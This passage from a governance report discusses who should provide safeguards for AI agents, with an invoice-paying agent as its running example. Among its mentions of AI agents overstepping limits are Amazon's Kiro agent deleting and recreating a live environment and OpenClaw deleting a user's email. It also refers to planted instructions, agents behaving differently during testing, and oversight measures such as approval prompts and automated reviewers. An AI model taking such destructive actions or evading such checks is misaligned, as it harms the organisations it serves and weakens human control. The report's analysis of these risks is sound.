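| Monitoring | Deploying organisation | It knows what a normal month looks like | An auditor, who compares the log with the bank's records |
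| Stopping the agent | Deploying organisation, with a control that the harness builder supplies | It can cancel the agent's logins as well as halt its programs | Whoever runs the shutdown drill |

Assigning each safeguard to the party best able to provide it makes clear who should enforce rules and limit what accounts can access. It works less well for planted instructions, because the model developer is best able to make the model resist them but can't make it resist them all. The other parties therefore have to plan for occasional failures, and a developer's good test results don't excuse a harness builder who leaves out the deny rules.

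Monitoring is also hard to assign to one party. The company can tell that a £1,450 payment to Harlow Paper is odd, but it sees only its own agent. A vendor may notice the same planted instruction appearing at a hundred customers in a week. Vendors should therefore watch for such patterns and warn their customers, but the company can't rely on them to spot a strange payment.

Dividing the burden is hardest when the deploying organisation is a small firm, because only the firm can open a restricted bank account for the agent, but it may have no employee who knows to do so. The harness builder can help by supplying a ready-made configuration for accounts work that denies the agent access to the payroll folder and blocks new payees. If the product lacks the controls a customer needs, IMDA suggests looking for another product or narrowing the task, for example by keeping the agent away from sensitive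 data.

The table has no row for the bookkeeper. She should give clear instructions, answer approval requests with care and report anything strange. IMDA asks much the same of users, and also asks them to attend training. But she knows less about the harness than anyone else involved and usually cannot change it. If the company's safety depends mainly on her vigilance, one of the other parties has probably neglected a duty.

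### When one company fills several roles

A company that both trains models and builds harnesses, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, can fix a weakness in the model or the harness, whichever is easier. But combining the roles removes a check, because an independent harness builder would have its own reasons to test the model thoroughly. Outside tests, such as those Anthropic commissioned from Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs, partly restore that check.

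A company that writes its own harness around a vendor's model is responsible for giving its staff safe defaults and rules that work, and no vendor will provide these for it.

The usual remedy is to give the roles to different people. In one of IMDA's case studies, PwC Singapore did this for an agent that drafts sections of internal reports. The use-case owner is responsible for whether the agent suits the purpose. A technology risk team advises on controls and access rights, a separate development team builds and monitors the system, and subject specialists review every draft before anyone relies on it. The invoice company has fewer people, but it can still have its IT contractor configure the limits, its finance manager approve them and its outside accountant compare the log with the bank statements each quarter.

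### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) system that shows customers what they are spending went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, make changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to @IT, a Japanese trade publication, the original job was to fix a minor bug.

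Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval for the change, though they normally would. One senior employee described two recent outages involving AI tools as "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the incident affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer enquiries. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action.

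Accounts of the second outage also differ. Employees linked it to an older assistant, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon told the newspaper that the incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

| | Press account | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| What started it | The agent chose to delete a live system | Someone had misconfigured a role |
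| Why the deletion went through | The agent had the operator's permissions, and no second person had to approve | The engineer's permissions were broader than expected |
| Whether AI mattered | Yes, because engineers let the agent work without intervening | No, its involvement was a coincidence |
| Where the fault lies | With Amazon, for how it deployed the tool | With the user |

Both accounts blame permissions that were too broad, but they differ over whose mistake that was. "User error" seems the wrong name for it, because limiting account permissions is the duty of the deploying organisation, in this case Amazon. After the incident, Amazon introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which an individual engineer could not have imposed. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* remarks that adding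 these measures only afterwards fits poorly with blaming the user. Amazon explains that it tries to learn from every incident, however small.

Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same system, and that narrower permissions would have stopped either of them. But the agent may still have mattered, because an engineer fixing a small bug may be much less likely to start by deleting the live environment. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, though it did not publish error rates.

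Neither side explains what happened at Kiro's approval prompt. The engineer may have approved the deletion, a failure of human approval that we would expect from Anthropic's study of testers. That would call for better prompts. Or someone may have already turned the prompts off, so that the safe default no longer applied, which would call for limits on who can do so.

Amazon built Kiro, deployed it and employed the engineers who used it, so blaming "user error" only moved the fault from one part of the company to another. If an outside customer's agent had deleted the customer's own system, the same reply would have put the whole loss on the customer. This matters for the invoice company, which has also given an agent a person's full permissions.

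### Why defaults move the burden

In its statement to The Decoder, AWS also said that Kiro puts developers in control and that "users need to configure which actions Kiro can take". Relying on configuration leaves the work of setting up a safeguard to the party that knows least about it. To benefit from an optional safeguard, a user has to know that it exists, understand what it does and turn it on before anything goes wrong. The harness builder already knows what the safeguard does, while many users first hear of a setting when they read about an incident.

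For example, IMDA describes the default settings of OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email, as permissive. It tells organisations to tighten them, for instance by restricting which messaging channels can reach the agent and giving it its own credentials. This is good advice, but every organisation that follows it repeats work that the project's developers could have done once.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a product has 10,000 customers, and 3,000 of them need a looser setting for their work. Changing the setting takes each of them half an hour, worth $15. A customer who has the looser setting without needing it has a 1% chance each year of losing $5,000, an average loss of $50 a year.

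| | Loose by default | Strict by default |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who change the setting | 5,000, at a cost of $75,000 | 3,000, at a cost of $45,000 |
| Customers exposed without need | 2,000, with an expected loss of $100,000 a year | None |
| Total in the first year | $175,000 | $45,000 |

The table leaves out the risk to the 3,000 customers who need the loose setting, because it is the same under either default. The result depends on how many customers need that setting. If 9,500 did, a strict default would cost them $142,500 in time and save the other 500 at most $25,000. A strict default is a poor choice for something nearly everybody has to turn off, such as a prompt before every file the agent reads. The calculation also assumes that people loosen only what they need, but the broad allow rules that Claude Code's users wrote suggest otherwise.

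### Who may loosen a default

The main argument for adjustable defaults is that no vendor can know what every customer is doing. Tencent's programming agent, CodeBuddy, asks before it edits files, runs commands or uses the network, and each user or organisation can change the default for a project. In IMDA's account, a trial project with no live passwords might justify looser settings for routine edits, while a project that can reach production systems calls for stricter ones. Prompts on the trial project would protect little and use up attention that users need for the other project.

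Rigid limits can also lead people to remove protection altogether. A programmer who can't exempt one harmless command may switch to a mode that skips every permission prompt, as many of Claude Code's users did. Customers also need to be able to tighten settings, as an accounts department would with a tool designed for programmers.

One argument for fixed limits is that people usually loosen a setting just after it has interrupted them, when they are poorly placed to weigh a rare loss. Another is that the person who saves time is often not the one who would be harmed. If a bookkeeper loosens a setting and salaries leak, for example, the bookkeeper's colleagues suffer. An agent that controls the screen may also be able to change any setting that a person can change there.

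In one of IMDA's case studies, Terminal 3, a data privacy company based in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Protected hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. Salaries and account numbers stay inside that hardware, so the agent never sees them. The company provided this description and doesn't report any attempt to break the system. But the design assigns decisions sensibly, because a named person sets the ceiling every month and nobody can raise it during a run.

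To satisfy both arguments, anyone who uses the agent should be able to make it more cautious, but only an administrator should be able to make it less cautious, for a limited time and with a record of who did it. A few limits should stay fixed while the agent is working. Guidance by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from four other countries includes among these the limits on the agent's power to change its own privileges. CodeBuddy also has a fixed limit of this sort. It asks again about a suspicious command even if the user has approved similar ones before.

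| Setting for the invoice agent | What the bookkeeper can do | What the administrator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Payments that need approval, now those over £500 | Lower the threshold | Raise it, up to the £2,000 limit |
| Suppliers the agent may pay | Suspend one | Add one, after the finance manager agrees |
| The ban on opening payroll files | Nothing | Nothing without the finance manager's agreement |
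| The ban on the agent's changing its own rules | Nothing | Nothing |

### What the Five Eyes agencies ask

On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026) and other security agencies from the "Five Eyes" countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) released joint guidance on agents. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), is not legally binding. Its central recommendation is that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. It also advises organisations to consider whether a repetitive process needs an agent at all, because simplifying or dropping the process may be safer.

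The guidance addresses its advice on design mainly to developers, on development to developers and vendors, and on deployment and operation to vendors and the organisations that run the agents. It has no section for the user who types the task. Developers should give each agent its own identity, build in points where a person can interrupt or approve, and set defaults that limit the damage when something fails. Those who deploy an agent should set it to stop and consult a person when it is uncertain, and widen its access gradually as evidence of good behaviour builds up.

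The agencies are especially clear that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a person must approve an action. This rules out relying on a model's training to make it ask, as OpenAI's Operator partly did, though a model may still ask additional questions.

One of the guidance's hypothetical scenarios could apply to the invoice agent. An organisation lets an agent handle purchasing, gives it wide access to financial systems, email and contracts to avoid friction, and reviews its permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The log looks normal because every action is recorded under the agent's trusted name. Under the table of duties, the organisation failed at scoping accounts and at monitoring, and better model training would not have made up for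 either failure.

On a strict reading, the agencies would let the invoice agent file invoices but not pay them, since bank access is sensitive. The guidance doesn't define "low-risk", so a company could argue that the term covers small payments to known suppliers from a restricted account with a daily limit. That argument is reasonable for a £340 payment the company could afford to lose, but it would not justify giving the agent the bookkeeper's login.

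### What the EU AI Act asks

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its rules on human oversight cover only "high-risk" systems. *Article 14* requires the provider, the party that supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, override its output and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

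Article 14 lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deploying organisation to carry out, or do both. A provider may therefore leave work to its customer, but it has to identify that work and tell the customer about it. This partly answers the complaint about optional safeguards, since the customer at least learns that they exist.

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act sets out the deploying organisation's duties. The organisation must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company that asked its bookkeeper to approve shell commands would struggle to show that she had that competence. The organisation must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a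 risk of the kind the Act defines, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

These duties do not apply yet. Under this year's amendments, they start on December 2, 2027 for systems classed as high-risk under Annex III of the Act, and on August 2, 2028 for those under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and judging creditworthiness, and Annex I concerns products already covered by EU safety laws.

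A system's use matters more here than its ability to operate a computer. Paying suppliers is not among the uses in Annex III, so the invoice agent probably falls outside both articles. If the company told the same agent to rank job applicants, the agent could well fall inside them. General office agents are hard to classify because one typed sentence can turn an ordinary use into a sensitive one. Article 14 refers to a system's intended purpose and to reasonably foreseeable misuse, which gives a vendor a reason to state plainly what its agent is not for. The company should also keep its own list of forbidden uses and have the harness enforce it where possible.

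### What Singapore's framework asks

Singapore launched its voluntary framework for agents on January 22, 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and updated it in May and June. It describes who does what inside an organisation in more detail than the other two. Senior leaders set the permitted uses and the limits on data. Product teams build, test and monitor the agent. Security teams set the minimum safeguards and attack the system to find its weaknesses. Users follow the policies and report problems.

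IMDA prefers limits enforced by ordinary code over instructions in a prompt, partly because different users write different prompts. If the approval system fails or the approver can't be reached, the system should deny the action by default. Organisations should also check whether approval still works by tracking how often people reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take to decide.

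These measures require few resources, but a low rejection rate is as ambiguous here as it was for Claude Code's users. The company would learn more from an occasional fake payment.

| | Five Eyes guidance | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Advice | Law for high-risk systems, from late 2027 | Voluntary |
| Asks of those who build the system | Separate identities, points for human control, fail-safe defaults | Oversight measures, built in or identified for the customer, and a way to stop | Limits in code, testing, disclosure of what the agent can do |
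| Asks of those who deploy it | Low-risk tasks only, least privilege, gradual expansion | Competent overseers, monitoring, logs, suspension if there is a risk | Named responsibilities, approval points, audits of approvers |
| Asks of the user | Little directly | Little, unless assigned to oversee | Training, following policy, reporting problems |

All three assign most of the work to harness builders and deploying organisations, as the table of duties does. They say less about the model developer, whose customers can't inspect its training and have to rely on test results and contracts.

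### Human approval and the move to automated review

There are good reasons for both human approval and automated review. The Five Eyes agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance. Three months after they published that view, Anthropic made an automated reviewer the default for many of its customers.

The agencies point out that agents can misread what people want, find loopholes in their goals and behave differently during testing. Methods for evaluating agents are still immature, so an organisation can't be confident that it has found these problems in advance. Until these methods mature, the agencies want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. A second model may also share the first one's weaknesses, while a person, such as the bookkeeper, at least brings different knowledge and may remember that the paper arrived soaked.

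The vendors answer that people often approve without really checking, as Anthropic's study of testers suggested, or turn approval off. IMDA also considers it impractical for people to oversee every step once an organisation runs many agents.

Both sides would accept automated review of ordinary work, so they disagree less than it seems. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also recommends a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. It suggests that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The two differ mostly on how much work counts as ordinary, and on whether an organisation should give an agent sensitive tasks at all.

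According to IMDA, Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, uses the stakes to decide how much its AI agent may do alone. It scored each type of request to its IT department by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The case study gives no error rates, so readers can't tell from it whether Dayos assigned the requests correctly, and some security teams would object to treating password resets as low-risk.

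Automated review also shifts the burden of judging an action from the user, who would otherwise answer a prompt, to the vendor that trained and configured the reviewer. This agrees with the principle for shell commands, which the vendor understands far better than a bookkeeper does, but not for payments, because the vendor knows nothing about Harlow Paper. The company should let the reviewer handle commands and have a person check unusual payments.

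### What is settled about liability

The organisation that deploys an agent can't shift responsibility onto the agent. IMDA holds that deploying organisations, and the people who oversee their agents, remain accountable for what the agents do. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* adds that although the framework is voluntary, organisations in Singapore are still legally accountable for their agents' actions. If the invoice agent sends Harlow Paper's £340 to a criminal, the company will normally still owe Harlow Paper the money.

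It is much less clear whether the company could recover the money from a vendor. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act give providers and deploying organisations separate duties, but neither divides a financial loss between them. Recovery would depend on the contract and the law of the country concerned. The Kiro outage is no guide here, because Amazon was both the vendor and the deploying organisation.

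A customer might argue that a permissive default was a defect, and the vendor might reply that its manual explained how to change it. The vendor might also argue that the customer's bookkeeper approved the payment, and the customer might reply that the approval prompt left out a crucial fact. If an automated reviewer approved the payment, no person made the decision. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that when several agents share a task, it can be hard to tell which component or design choice caused an error. A company that can't show the cause will struggle to prove that someone else was at fault.

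Until courts or lawmakers settle such questions, much depends on the contract. IMDA advises organisations to make clear who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and to reconsider the deployment if the contract leaves gaps. The invoice company would have its strongest claim if the harness ignored a deny rule, because enforcing rules is the builder's job and the log can show what happened. The company should ask for a clause that covers this. A vendor is unlikely to accept responsibility for a payment that the company's own rules allowed, so the company should set the agent's daily limit at an amount it can afford to lose.
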